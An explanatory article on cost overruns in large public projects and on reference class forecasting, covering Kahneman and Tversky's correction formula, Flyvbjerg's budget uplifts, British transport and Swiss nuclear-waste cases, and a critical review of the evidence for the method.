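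Since 2000, Norway has required outside consultants to check the cost estimates of its largest state projects before parliament approves a budget. Since 2005, consultants have also reviewed the choice of concept at an earlier stage. Parliament usually sets the budget at a level that should be enough in about 85 percent of cases. Staying within such a budget is easier than keeping to a first estimate, so it is weak evidence that early estimates have improved. The earlier review seems more important, because in the 12 Norwegian projects with exceptionally high overruns, most of the increase came before implementation began, and a check just before the budget vote would have come too late to prevent it.

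### Money spent on early planning

Sindhu measured planning by the share of each project's budget spent on front-end planning, using 439 industrial projects from the Construction Industry Institute's database. He correlated this share with cost performance and with the cost of changes. A positive correlation with cost performance means that projects with more planning tended to have smaller overruns, and a negative correlation with the cost of changes means that they tended to have fewer or cheaper changes. Asterisks mark correlations that chance would produce less than 5 percent of the time.

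| Group of projects | Planning share and cost performance | Planning share and cost of changes |
|---|---|---|
| One company designs and builds | 0.23* | −0.51* |
| Manager guarantees a maximum price | −0.22 | 0.23 |
| Builders bid on a finished design | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| Simple projects | 0.06 | −0.27* |
| Complex projects | 0.26* | −0.35* |
| New facilities | 0.02 | −0.57* |
| Expansions | −0.05 | −0.15 |
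| Renovations | 0.23* | −0.24 |

The link with changes is stronger and more consistent than the link with cost performance, which is weak and appears in only some of the groups. This makes sense if planning settles the design early but has little effect on wages, the weather or the price of steel. Planning plausibly helps complex projects and renovations most, because they have more hidden difficulties to find, such as old wiring behind a wall. However, Sindhu ran many tests on overlapping groups, and he cautions that correlations can't establish cause and effect.

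Spending more on planning also correlated with better schedule performance, but only among projects with a guaranteed maximum price. The correlation there was 0.54, based on a small number of projects.

Evidence from NASA on early spending is contradictory. In *The critical role of advanced technology investments*, Mankins, a former NASA technologist, recalls a mid-1980s analysis by the agency's budget office. It found that for every project that kept its overrun below 40 percent, NASA had first spent at least 5 to 10 percent of the project's cost on studies and technology. Mankins argues that developing a new technology before the project begins costs much less than fixing problems afterwards.

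The claim is second-hand, and Mankins doesn't give figures for the individual projects. If it is true, projects need early spending to keep overruns small, but a project that spends the money could still have a large one.

The way the budget office calculated the share matters too, because according to Mankins it compared early spending with the project's final cost, which includes any overrun. Suppose two missions each have a budget of $100 million and spend $6 million on early studies. If one ends up costing $110 million and the other $200 million, early studies make up 5.5 percent of the first mission's final cost but only 3 percent of the second's. The second mission then appears to have spent less on planning, although both spent the same amount.

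Sindhu's method has the opposite problem, because he divided planning costs by the budget. Suppose a plant will cost $100 million and its owner spends $3 million on planning. If the budget is a realistic $100 million, the planning share is 3 percent and there is no overrun. If the budget is only $75 million, the share rises to 4 percent and the plant overruns by a third, so the low estimate makes planning look harmful. This may be one reason the correlations he found between planning and cost performance are so weak, whereas the NASA claim probably exaggerates the benefit of planning.

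Later studies of NASA did not confirm the claim. The appendix to the National Research Council's report, *Findings and Recommendations from Primary References*, lists the results of earlier reviews of the agency's cost growth. Three found no discernible correlation between cost performance and the share of funds spent in Phase B, the preliminary design stage. Two of the three still recommended spending more time and money on defining missions at the start, as did four other reviews.

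The recommendation could still be consistent with the finding. NASA may spend most on early work for the missions that need new instruments, which are also the most likely to overrun. Those missions might have overrun by even more if NASA had spent less on their early stages. But the data are equally consistent with the extra money having achieved nothing.

Spending is also a crude measure of what a team has learned. One of the reviews that found no link with spending did find a possible link between lower cost growth and finishing a substantial amount of work before the critical design review, at which NASA checks the detailed design. A mission that spends $5 million on reports about a new camera is unlikely to learn that the camera overheats, but it probably would if it spent the same money on building and testing a prototype.

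The National Research Council compared two ways NASA chooses missions. Scientists propose some missions in competitions, and NASA typically selects these after spending only 1 to 2 percent of their total cost. NASA assigns other missions directly, usually after more preparation.

| | Competitive missions | Directed missions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of missions | 22 | 18 |
| Average initial cost | $90 million | $296 million |
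| Cost growth beyond reserves | 25% | 15% |

The committee attributed the difference partly to immature technology, which fits the case for early planning. But competitive missions were also much smaller, and costs generally grew more on small missions, by 48 percent on the ten smallest compared with 15 percent on the ten largest. Competition also encourages low estimates. According to the National Research Council, proposals faced little or no penalty for an unrealistic cost as long as it stayed under the official limit. Any of these differences could account for the gap of ten percentage points.

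The committee proposed a remedy for several of the possible causes. After choosing a mission, NASA would spend up to 5 percent of the target cost on testing its riskiest technology and improving the estimate. The sum should be large enough to reduce the risk significantly, but small enough that NASA could abandon the mission without worrying about the waste. NASA would then get an independent estimate and either approve the mission, keep working on the problems or cancel. Unlike a longer Phase B on a mission that NASA has already committed to, this plan would let NASA take bad news into account when deciding whether to proceed.

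The committee reports that NASA's detailed engineering estimates of mission costs have generally been less accurate than statistical estimates based on past missions. Project staff usually build up the engineering estimates from the labour, materials and subcontracts that the design requires. Independent estimators use formulas that relate the cost of past missions to features such as mass, power and complexity. These formulas allow for redesigns, late instruments and changed requirements because the costs of past missions included them.

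## How reference class forecasting works

Reference class forecasting looks at how similar past projects turned out, which is a simpler way to use them than NASA's cost formulas. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a version for forecasts of all kinds in 1977, and Flyvbjerg later adapted the idea to construction budgets. The two versions use different calculations and correct slightly different errors.

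### Kahneman and Tversky's five steps

Suppose a museum wants to know how long it will take to build a new gallery. Under Kahneman and Tversky's procedure, it begins by choosing a reference class, such as galleries that other museums have built. It then finds out how long those took, including how much the times varied. Say the average was 20 months. Next, the museum's own team makes an intuitive estimate from what it knows about this gallery, and says 10 months. The fourth step is to judge how well estimates of this sort predict what happens, as a correlation $r$ between 0 and 1. Finally, the museum moves the team's estimate towards the class average:

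$$\text{corrected estimate} = \text{class mean} + r \times (\text{intuitive estimate} - \text{class mean})$$

If $r$ is 0.4, the corrected estimate is $20 + 0.4 \times (10 - 20) = 16$ months. The museum should expect 20 months if such estimates had no predictive value ($r = 0$), and its team's estimate of 10 months if they were perfect ($r = 1$).

A museum that has kept its old estimates and the actual times can calculate $r$ from them. Otherwise, it can ask the team how often they would correctly predict which of two galleries will take longer. If the answer is a proportion $p$, then $2p - 1$ is a rough substitute for $r$. A team that answers 70 percent gets 0.4, and one that answers 50 percent, which is no better than guessing, gets 0. Kahneman and Tversky warn that people may overrate their own record, partly because a strong first impression that proved right is easy to remember.

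The correction is necessary because people tend to make their forecasts as extreme as their impressions. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an editor likes a manuscript better than 19 out of 20 comparable books, so he predicts sales in the top 5 percent, even though he would admit that sales are hard to predict. If he expects 12,000 copies when the average for such books is 4,000, and $r$ is 0.6, the corrected forecast is 8,800.

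A method like this will almost never predict a record-breaking best-seller, and the editor might object to that. But a fallible forecaster can identify a few exceptional books only by wrongly calling many others exceptional.

Under standard statistical assumptions, the same correlation, $r$, also gives the forecast's range, which is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times as wide as the range for the class. Suppose nine out of ten galleries took between 8 and 32 months, a range of 24 months. With an $r$ of 0.4, the range for the new gallery is 92 percent as wide, or 22 months. Kahneman and Tversky report that many of their students were surprised by how little precision they gained.

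The formula corrects for intuitive estimates that are too extreme in both directions, but planners' estimates tend to be too low. If museum teams typically predict 10 months and take 20, a team that predicts 10 is typical, so its best forecast is 20 months rather than the 16 the formula gives.

The museum can detect this problem with a check that Kahneman and Tversky suggest for another purpose. It asks its team what share of the galleries in the class looked easier to build than theirs, and what share took less than 10 months. Suppose the team thinks its gallery is about average, so half of the others looked easier, but fewer than one in ten took less than 10 months. Then the low estimate has little to do with this particular gallery, and the formula will remove only part of the error.

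Kahneman and Tversky had some experience using their procedures and thought them feasible. But they stressed that nobody had evaluated the procedures systematically, and offered them only as suggestions for better practice.

### From past overruns to a budget

One of their suggestions was to forecast a project's percentage overrun instead of its cost. Development projects in different technologies may have little in common, but each needs a cost estimate, and the overrun measures how realistic that estimate was.

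In Flyvbjerg's version, described in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, the forecaster finds a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their overruns and places the new project in it. In practice, the forecaster does this by adding an uplift to the base estimate, the expected cost before any allowance for risk. The size of the uplift depends on how large a chance of overrun the funder will accept.

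Suppose ten past projects had overruns of −5, 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 45, 60, 100 and 200 percent, and the base estimate for a new one is 100 million.

| Budget for the new project | Uplift | Past projects for which this uplift would have sufficed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0% | 2 of 10 |
| 120 million | 20% | 5 of 10 |
| 146.5 million | 46.5% | 7 of 10 |
| 160 million | 60% | 8 of 10 |
| 200 million | 100% | 9 of 10 |
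| 300 million | 200% | 10 of 10 |

A funder who accepts a 50 percent chance of overrun would set the budget at 120 million, and one who wants to be 80 percent sure of staying within budget would set it at 160 million. The average outcome is 146.5 million, higher than the first budget, because one project in the class tripled in cost. Extra certainty also becomes more expensive, since covering nine projects instead of eight takes another 40 million and covering all ten takes 100 million more.

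Flyvbjerg recommends the 50 percent (median) uplift for funders with many projects, reasoning that savings on some can pay for overruns on others. But if a few overruns are very large, as in the example of the 100 space missions, budgets based on the median will be too small in total, and these funders need the average uplift instead.

Kahneman and Tversky's formula also works for overruns. A planner who trusts his base estimate predicts an overrun of zero. If the class mean is 46.5 percent and $r$ is 0, the corrected forecast is an overrun of 46.5 percent. An average uplift therefore gives no weight to his belief that he will stay on budget. But it is still based on his estimate of the project's size, so a road he estimates at twice the cost of another is still forecast to cost twice as much after the uplift.

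### Uplifts for British transport

In 2003, the UK Treasury said that people appraising public projects were systematically too optimistic, and told them to correct their estimates using data from past projects. The Department for Transport commissioned uplifts for this purpose, which Flyvbjerg, Glenting and Rønnest set out in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004). The consultancy Oxford Global Projects recalculated them from a much larger collection in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020). These are the cost uplifts from both for a project at the decision to build:

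| | Projects in class, 2004 | 50% / 80% uplift, 2004 | Projects in class, 2020 | 50% / 80% uplift, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% / 32% | 977 | 16% / 47% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% / 57% | 355 | 19% / 60% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% / 55% | 117 | 20% / 62% |

The uplift that gives a rail project a 50 percent chance of staying within budget fell by half when the reference class grew from 46 projects to 355. For a railway with a base estimate of £1 billion, this would have cut the budget by £210 million, even though no one had learned anything new about the railway.

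Flyvbjerg describes the first recorded use of the uplifts, in October 2004. The promoter of a second tram line in Edinburgh had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million for contingency and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Ove Arup, an engineering firm reviewing the plan for the Scottish Parliament, applied the rail uplifts to the base cost instead. This gave £357 million for a 50 percent chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80 percent chance.

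Ove Arup thought even these figures were probably too low, because the uplifts came from estimates made at the decision to build, and the tram line was still at a much earlier stage. The 2004 guidance had no uplifts for projects at that early stage.

The 2020 update added them. A British transport scheme passes through a strategic outline business case, which makes the initial argument for it, then an outline business case and finally a full one, on which the government bases its decision to build. The recommended uplifts for rail were:

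| Stage of the estimate | 50% uplift | Average uplift | 80% uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic outline | 19% | 56% | 121% |
| Outline | 19% | 33% | 77% |
| Full | 19% | 30% | 60% |

The consultants had not expected the 50 percent uplift to stay the same. They suggest that planners tend to stay close to their first figure, and that many risks disappear only during construction. Large changes of scope affect a minority of projects, so they would raise the upper end of the distribution but not the middle. Eliasson similarly found that the costs of most Swedish projects hardly changed during planning, while a few rose sharply.

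However, the evidence on stages is weaker than the table suggests. The 80 percent uplifts for roads, rail, and bridges and tunnels all rise by exactly 17 percentage points at the outline stage and 61 at the strategic outline stage. The consultants seem to have estimated the effect of the stage once and added it to every type of project. If so, the figures can't show whether early planning reduces risk more for railways than for roads.

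The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) recommended the average uplifts, which were 56, 33 and 30 percent for rail and 46, 23 and 20 percent for roads at the three stages. These averages exclude the top and bottom 5 percent of projects so that a few very large overruns don't dominate the figure, but this also makes the uplift too small to cover such overruns.

The department used the uplifts to judge whether a scheme was worth its cost, not to set the contingency in its budget. In one of its examples, a road at the outline stage has a base cost of £95 million and benefits of £200 million. The 23 percent uplift raises the cost to £117 million, so the benefits are 1.7 times the cost. An overrun of 40 percent on the base cost would reduce this ratio to 1.5 and put the road in a lower category of value for money. The department calculated a 26 percent chance of an overrun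 above 40 percent, based on the distribution of past overruns.

### The Swiss nuclear waste programme

Switzerland plans to bury its nuclear waste deep underground. The operators of its nuclear power plants pay for this in advance, and their payments depend on a cost estimate that they update every five years. If the estimate is too low, the shortfall may be discovered only after the companies no longer exist, and the public will have to pay it. The Swiss Energy Foundation had recommended raising a 30 percent safety surcharge to 100 percent, and it commissioned an outside forecast to check this recommendation.

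For *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2018), Budzier, Flyvbjerg and colleagues had usable cost data for only 22 waste storage projects. They considered adding 194 nuclear power plants and 31 underground mines, and tested whether the three types of project had similar overruns. Overruns did not differ significantly between the storage projects and the power plants, but those two groups together differed from the mines. The researchers therefore used only the 216 nuclear projects as the reference class.

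The resulting uplifts were 67 percent for a 50 percent chance of staying within budget and 202 percent for an 80 percent chance. They raised the base estimate from about 8.2 billion Swiss francs to about 14 billion and 25 billion, respectively. The operators had allowed for an uplift of 23 percent, which would have been enough for only 28 percent of the past projects.

Power plants make up nine tenths of this class, so the uplifts reflect overruns on reactors much more than on waste storage. The test for similarity was also weak because it compared so few storage projects. It found no significant difference between the 11 that held high-level waste, where the median overrun was 40 percent, and the 11 that held less radioactive waste, where it was 73 percent. It also found no significant difference between either group and the 11 shallower mines, where the median was 33 percent.

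The median overrun of the 20 deepest mines was zero. A planner who saw the Swiss repository mainly as a deep excavation might have used them as the reference class and concluded that the budget needed no uplift for a 50 percent chance of staying within it. That would probably have been a mistake, since both groups of storage projects overran significantly more than the deep mines. The choice of class could change the repository's budget by more than 5 billion francs.

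Budzier and colleagues measured past overruns from the decision to build, but they applied the resulting uplifts to a 2016 estimate for the Swiss programme, which was not expected to reach that decision until 2031. The British figures for early estimates suggest that the 80 percent uplift may therefore be too low, although it could also be too high because most of the past projects were power plants.

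### Broad and narrow classes

Kahneman and Tversky illustrate the choice of reference class with a publisher forecasting a book's sales. Other books by the same author are the most natural comparison, but there may be so few that the new book's sales fall outside their range. Hardback novels are numerous but too varied to help much in forecasting its sales. Kahneman and Tversky thought books on the same topic might be the best compromise.

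Small classes give erratic uplifts, especially for the higher levels of certainty. In the invented class of ten, the uplift for 80 percent certainty is 60 percent because one project overran by that amount. If it had overrun by 90 percent, the uplift would be 90 percent. The 2020 British update had only six bridges and tunnels from the UK. Their uplift for 50 percent certainty was 51 percent, compared with 20 percent for the international class of 117. The consultants considered fewer than 20 projects too few and recommended the international figure.

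The road data included 202 British projects. Several tests found that overruns on these differed from overruns on roads elsewhere, so the recommended reference class was purely British. With that class, the uplift needed to cover the overruns on 80 percent of projects fell from 47 to 37 percent.

Using statistical tests to choose a class is flawed, though, because a test is less likely to detect a difference when there are fewer cases. Forecasters will therefore combine different kinds of project most readily when they know least about them. Failing to find a difference between six British bridges and tunnels and those elsewhere is very weak evidence that they are alike.

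Another option is to keep a broad class but count the most similar projects more heavily. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 papers, describes several such methods, including one in which experts judge the similarity. Suppose an expert thinks a new project most resembles the three in the invented class that overran by 45, 60 and 100 percent, and counts each three times. The 50 percent uplift then rises from 20 to 45 percent, and the 80 percent uplift from 60 to 100 percent.

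An optimistic expert could just as easily judge that the new project is most like the three cheapest ones. Choosing the class and weights before looking at the overruns would make this harder.

### Objections and replies

Projects in a reference class don't have to look alike, as long as their estimates tend to go wrong by similar amounts. The method can therefore still work when planners object, as they often do, that their project is unique. Flyvbjerg thinks it helps most when a project is new to its planners but uses technology that is well known elsewhere, and he thinks most projects are like this.

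The objection is more serious for new technology. Budzier and colleagues acknowledge that no project anywhere was an adequate reference for the Swiss design. Flyvbjerg also accepts that the method can miss outcomes more extreme than any in the past. Still, a project's novelty is not a good reason to expect a smaller overrun than usual. The Department for Transport allowed higher uplifts for particularly novel schemes.

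Reference class forecasting corrects an estimate without explaining why it was wrong, and some critics object to this. An explanation isn't necessary as long as the causes of past overruns will affect the new project in the same way. But if a ministry now drills twice as many test holes before estimating as it used to, its past overruns may be a poor guide to future ones.

The selection effect causes a similar problem. In the earlier example of a buyer choosing the lower of two unbiased estimates, the average overrun was 12 percent. A 12 percent uplift corrects the chosen project's estimate on average, but if the buyer adds it to every proposal before choosing, the estimates will be 12 percent too high on average.

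An uplift can also count the same risk twice. Suppose a planner estimates a base cost of 100 million and adds 15 million for bad ground and late permits. These problems also contributed to past overruns, so adding a 30 percent uplift to the 115 million would count them again. The British answer is to apply the uplift to the base cost alone, which gives 130 million. The Department for Transport would have treated the planner's 115 million and the uplifted 130 million as alternative estimates of the same cost, and would normally have expected appraisals to use the uplifted one. Ove Arup did much the same in Edinburgh, replacing the promoter's £64 million allowance with the uplift.

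This works only if the past estimates also exclude contingency. The British update removed contingency from past estimates, but Budzier and colleagues could not tell how much the estimates for past nuclear projects had included. If those estimates already contained a 10 percent contingency, the Swiss operators' allowance would have been enough for about 17 percent of past projects, not 28 percent. The recommended uplifts may therefore have been too low.

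Builders have a saying that reserves get spent because they are there. If a contractor knows that a 100 million project has a budget of 160 million, he has less reason to keep costs down. To counter this, Flyvbjerg recommends tight contracts and incentives for promoters to control costs. A funder can also withhold part of the money from the project manager. The Department for Transport suggested giving a project enough to cover its average outcome and holding a larger reserve for the whole portfolio.

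These precautions also matter for later forecasts. If builders spend their reserves needlessly, final costs rise and their projects enter the reference class with larger overruns. The next project then gets a larger uplift, which gives its builders more to spend.

Promoters who understate costs on purpose can also cancel out an uplift by lowering the base estimate. If Edinburgh's promoter had known that reviewers would add 57 percent, he could have claimed a base cost of £162 million, and the uplift would only have brought it back to the original £255 million. Flyvbjerg therefore argues that where deliberate understatement is the main problem, the method needs independent reviewers, and that promoters should bear the risk of their own forecasts.

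### How detailed analysis can help

Knowing more about a project can improve the choice of class. If a design shows that station buildings make up £100 million of a £300 million railway scheme, the planner can treat the track and the stations as separate sub-projects. With the British uplifts for the outline stage, the £200 million of track becomes £266 million and the £100 million of stations becomes £148 million, a total of £414 million. Treating the whole scheme as railway would give £399 million.

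A detailed list of risks, each with its cost and probability, can also show that a project is in the wrong class. The Department for Transport advised promoters to calculate one estimate from such a list and another by applying the uplift. It expected the uplifted estimate to be higher usually, because past overruns include problems nobody had listed. If the list gives the higher estimate, the project may belong in a riskier class than the standard one.

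Promoters can use a similar argument to ask for a smaller uplift, but they need better evidence. The department was willing to consider one if the risk assessment drew on a large database of similar schemes, allowed for risks that nobody could quantify, and came with checks such as a review of the costs by independent experts. Budzier and colleagues also warn that adjusting an uplift without hard evidence can bring the optimism back.

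Detailed planning can also justify a larger $r$ in Kahneman and Tversky's formula. Suppose the museum surveys the ground and the old wiring, and its team raises the estimate for the gallery from 10 months to 14. In the museum's records, teams that had done such a survey were right 85 percent of the time about which of two galleries would take longer, so $r$ rises from 0.4 to 0.7. The corrected forecast is $20 + 0.7 \times (14 - 20) = 15.8$ months, almost the same as the 16 months forecast before the survey, but the range around it narrows from 22 months to 17. If the survey had found no problems and the estimate had stayed at 10 months, the forecast would have fallen to 13.

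The larger $r$ must be based on a record of estimates and outcomes, because people who know a project well may feel more certain about it without estimating it more accurately, like the software teams in Jørgensen's study that claimed very good technical knowledge. Without such records, a museum can't tell whether its survey has made the estimate more reliable or only the team more confident.

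## Tests of reference class forecasting on real projects

Researchers have tested reference class forecasting in two main ways. Some work out what the method would have forecast for projects that are already finished. Others compare overruns in places that adopted the method with overruns elsewhere or in earlier years. The retrospective tests mostly favour the method, though the gains can be small. An organisation can reduce its overruns just by setting bigger budgets, so the comparisons of overruns are less impressive than they seem.

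### Forecasting finished projects

A fair retrospective test uses only information that was available before the project began. To forecast the cost of an office refurbishment that started in 2012, a researcher can use only refurbishments completed by then. The researcher compares the actual cost with this forecast and with those from other methods.

*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared the method with two common alternatives, one of which was Monte Carlo simulation. In this simulation, a computer picks a random cost for each part of a project from a range the planner has chosen, adds up the costs, and repeats this thousands of times. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* calls this a "semi outside view", because it can use past data but still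 depends on the project manager's assumptions.

The other alternative was earned value management, which extrapolates from progress so far. Suppose a firm has budgeted €100,000 for refurbishing an office and has spent €60,000 by the time half the work is done. If the other half costs the same, the total will be €120,000.

Cantarelli and colleagues describe a test of reference class forecasting on a single construction project, with four reference classes ranging from construction projects in general to the finishing of offices. The method gave the best forecasts of both cost and time, but it outperformed the other methods only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. Its forecasts were also the most stable, though that counts for little, because a forecast that stays fixed from the start is perfectly stable even if it is wrong.

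A manager can use both past projects and progress data in a forecast. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2017), in *Improving project forecast accuracy by integrating earned value management with exponential smoothing*, used a formula that gives recent progress more weight than older progress. If the refurbishment ran far over budget in its first month but has kept to budget since, this formula predicts a lower final cost than simple extrapolation. Batselier's dissertation, *Empirical evaluation of existing and novel approaches for project forecasting and control* (2016), reports that the formula considerably improved on the best earlier methods, especially when combined with a reference class. Some of the improvement came from the extra weight on recent progress, so this is weaker evidence for reference classes by themselves.

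A larger test shows how much the choice of class matters. In *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam asked 76 project managers in Belgium and Italy which features, such as industry or size, best identify similar projects. They then used the six best features to form reference classes from 52 real projects. The table gives their preliminary results as percentage-point improvements over the original forecasts. A negative number means the forecasts got worse.

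| Features used to form the class | Time | Cost | Time, with an uplift that allows for variance | Cost, with an uplift that allows for variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 1.13 | −9.15 | −7.37 |
| 3 | 3.56 | 2.65 | −7.46 | −4.67 |
| 5 | 6.89 | 3.82 | −4.21 | −2.02 |
| 6 | 6.56 | 3.15 | −3.60 | −1.86 |
| Average for 1 to 6 | 4.30 | 2.58 | −6.36 | −4.06 |

The improvements are modest. If the original cost forecasts were wrong by 20 percent on average, the usual correction would reduce the average error to a little over 17 percent. Classes based on five features did best, but they may have been very small. Even if each feature had only two possible values, five features would divide the 52 projects among 32 possible groups.

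The last two columns show that a cautious uplift can make a forecast worse. Servranckx and colleagues suspect that allowing for the variance of past errors raised the estimates too far. An owner who wants to be fairly sure of staying within budget may still prefer the higher figure, but shouldn't treat it as a prediction of the project's cost.

In a study of 369 public buildings in Turkey, summarised by Cantarelli and colleagues, Bayram and Al-Jibouri found that detailed estimates that priced the separate items of work were no more accurate than rough ones based on floor area. Applying uplifts to the rough estimates made them considerably more accurate. In another study, of 420 public buildings in Turkey, Bayram and Al-Jibouri found that reference class forecasting worked best before the design was done. Once detailed estimates were available, statistical formulas, including a simple regression,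 worked better. A regression also uses data from past projects, so this result does not show that the inside view is better.

### Estimates that an Australian road authority used

In a retrospective test, nobody's funding depends on the forecast, and promoters can't offset the uplift by lowering estimates they have already made. To find out how the method works in practice, researchers need estimates that organisations made with it.

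Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic (2010), in *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches*, studied an Australian state road authority that used a mixture of estimating methods. In its manual, the authority told estimators to add 10 to 20 percent for risk to a detailed estimate, or 20 to 35 percent to an earlier, conceptual one. It had based these ranges on its past projects, and also required estimators to check their figures against historical costs.

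The researchers compared the authority's detailed estimates with those of two other groups. Australian contractors had probably added a fixed percentage for risk, chosen by intuition or experience. A team estimating water projects had instead held workshops to set a range for each component, then combined the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. A negative error means a project cost less than its estimate.

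| | Road authority | Contractors | Water projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 36 | 38 | 11 |
| Average error | −9.7% | 3.9% | −3.5% |
| Standard deviation | 14.5 | 10.1 | 6.0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the road authority's approach was more accurate than the contractors', because its projects were more likely to come in under budget. This is an odd definition of accuracy, since the authority's average error was further from zero and its errors were at least as spread out. The square root of the average squared error, which reflects both bias and spread, was about 17 percent for the authority, 11 percent for the contractors and 7 percent for the water projects.

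Setting a budget too high also ties up money. A road budgeted at A$100 million would have cost about A$90 million on average, and the authority could have promised the other A$10 million to another road.

The comparison may be unfair to the authority, though. The contractors' figures came from a questionnaire that only 41 of 200 project managers returned, and managers whose projects went well may have been more willing to answer. Managers were also supposed to replace the original budget with any new one the client had agreed to during the project. The water projects were a different kind of work, and a single team had estimated all of them. Their good results are encouraging for detailed estimates that include a range for every component, but 11 projects are too few to be conclusive.

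The researchers also compared the authority's average error with an average overrun of 34.7 percent in earlier studies of roads, railways, mines and other projects. This comparison probably makes the authority look too good, because its figures came from detailed estimates rather than early ones, and estimates get more accurate as a design advances.

### British projects before and after 2003

Britain made reference class forecasting compulsory for large public projects in 2003. An earlier review for the Treasury had found that 50 large public projects cost an average of 38 percent more than estimated. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) found an average overrun of 5 percent across 39 transport projects that were approved after the change and completed before 2019.

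The two groups of projects are quite different, because the earlier review covered large public procurement in general, whereas 35 of the 39 later projects were roads. Park would have preferred matching records from before 2003, but the government no longer kept them. Park also measured overruns only from when the design was complete, by which time much of a project's cost growth has often happened.

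The improvement appeared only in projects that the government procured in the traditional way, where the average overrun fell from 47 to 4 percent. Among privately financed projects, it rose from 1 to 9 percent. Park suggests that the method had little to correct in these projects because private investors had little reason to understate costs. But the earlier group included only 11 privately financed projects and the later one only eight, so the increase may be due to chance.

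Construction methods and cost estimates might have improved after 2003 even without reference class forecasting. To allow for this, Park compared the British projects with 68 American ones from the same period, which used Monte Carlo simulation instead. British budgets were meant to be enough in 50 percent of cases and American ones in 70 percent, so Park also calculated what the British overruns would have been with budgets set at the 70 percent level.

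| | UK, actual budgets | UK, budgets raised to the 70% level | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overrun | 5.3% | −4.7% | 7.7% |
| Median overrun | −4.8% | −13.8% | 0% |
| Standard deviation | 39.7 | 35.8 | 27.2 |
| Largest overrun | 176% | 150% | 127% |

About 62 percent of the British projects stayed within their actual budgets, 12 percentage points more than intended. Only 53 percent of the American projects did, 17 points fewer than intended. Chance could easily explain the British result, since budgets set exactly right would do at least this well about one time in ten. Chance is much less likely to explain the American shortfall.

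British projects did better with reference class forecasting in both comparisons, but the size of the improvement differed. The average overrun fell by 33 percentage points after 2003, while the gap between Britain and America was only 2.4 points with the actual budgets and 12.4 points with the British budgets raised to the American level of safety. For roads alone, the gap with the raised budgets was not quite statistically significant.

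The American figures also show that a country can have low average overruns without using reference class forecasting, so it is hard to believe that the method caused most of the British fall. Figures for American projects from before 2003 would have shown whether overruns fell there too.

Cantarelli and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the method gives more accurate forecasts than Monte Carlo simulation. The study is better evidence that the method's forecasts are less biased. The British errors were more widely scattered, and a measure that combines bias and spread puts the typical error at about 40 percent for British projects and 28 percent for American ones. Raising the British budgets reduces the British figure only to 36 percent. A few very large errors can strongly affect this measure, but the results still don't show that British planners were better at predicting the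 cost of an individual road.

Park also hoped to settle a disagreement between Kahneman and Flyvbjerg. Flyvbjerg thought the method had little potential where planners understate costs on purpose. Kahneman told Park in 2015 that it should work against both honest optimism and deliberate understatement, because the forecast comes directly from past results. Park thinks the British figures support Kahneman. They suggest that promoters didn't completely cancel out the uplifts by lowering their base estimates. But nobody knows how many of these promoters would have lied, so we can't learn much from the figures about how well the method works against lying.

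### How a larger budget reduces the overrun

If a budget includes an uplift, the measured overrun will fall even if the project costs exactly as much as before:

$$\text{new overrun} = \frac{1 + \text{old overrun}}{1 + \text{uplift}} - 1$$

Suppose a road has a base estimate of £100 million and costs £120 million, an overrun of 20 percent. Adding a 15 percent uplift to the estimate raises the budget to £115 million and reduces the overrun to 4.3 percent, even though the builders do nothing differently and taxpayers still pay £120 million.

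This arithmetic may explain much of the British result. An uplift of 31 percent would reduce an average overrun of 38 percent to 5 percent. But for roads, Britain's 2004 uplift for a 50 percent chance of staying within budget was only 15 percent, which would have reduced 38 percent to 20 percent. The starting point of 38 percent is probably too high for roads, however. Liu and colleagues list an earlier collection of 167 roads with an average overrun of 20 percent. Adding 15 percent to their budgets would have reduced that to 4.3 percent, close to the 4.7 percent average for the British roads in Park's study.

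The close match could be a coincidence, since not all of the 167 roads were British and some of the later budgets may not have included the standard uplift. Still, the result is about what one would expect if the uplift had changed only the budgets.

Overruns can fall while costs rise. If the builders spend £125 million because the budget is larger, the measured overrun falls from 20 percent to 8.7 percent, but the road costs £5 million more.

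A realistic cost forecast is useful even if it doesn't make the road any cheaper. A ministry that expects to pay £120 million can plan its other spending properly, and it doesn't have to stop work halfway through to look for more money.

### Evidence of better decisions and lower costs

A better forecast improves a decision only if it leads someone to choose differently, for example by rejecting a bad project or picking a cheaper design. To measure this, researchers need to know what officials would have approved without the correction, and whether the projects they rejected would have been worth building.

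Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan (2022) examined 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank financed between 1975 and 2015. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, the study found that reference class forecasting would have prevented some dams that turned out to cost more than they were worth, but would also have stopped some good ones. Overall, it would not have improved the economic performance of the World Bank's hydropower projects.

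An ordinary uplift raises the estimate for every dam by the same percentage, even though some dams will overrun more than others. Suppose a dam has a base estimate of $100 million and would bring benefits worth $130 million. A 50 percent uplift raises the estimate to $150 million, so the bank turns the dam down. The bank avoids a loss of $50 million if the dam would really have cost $180 million, but gives up a gain of $20 million if it would have cost $110 million. The uplift is the same in both cases, but a closer study of the site might distinguish them.

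This doesn't mean that officials should ignore the uplift. Approving dams on estimates that are usually too low also leads to bad decisions.

To show that the method lowers costs, researchers would have to compare the final costs of similar projects, such as the cost per kilometre of road, instead of how far they exceeded their budgets. A government could add uplifts to budgets in a randomly chosen half of its regions and compare final costs with those in the other half. It would also need to record base estimates separately, in case promoters lowered them once they expected an uplift.

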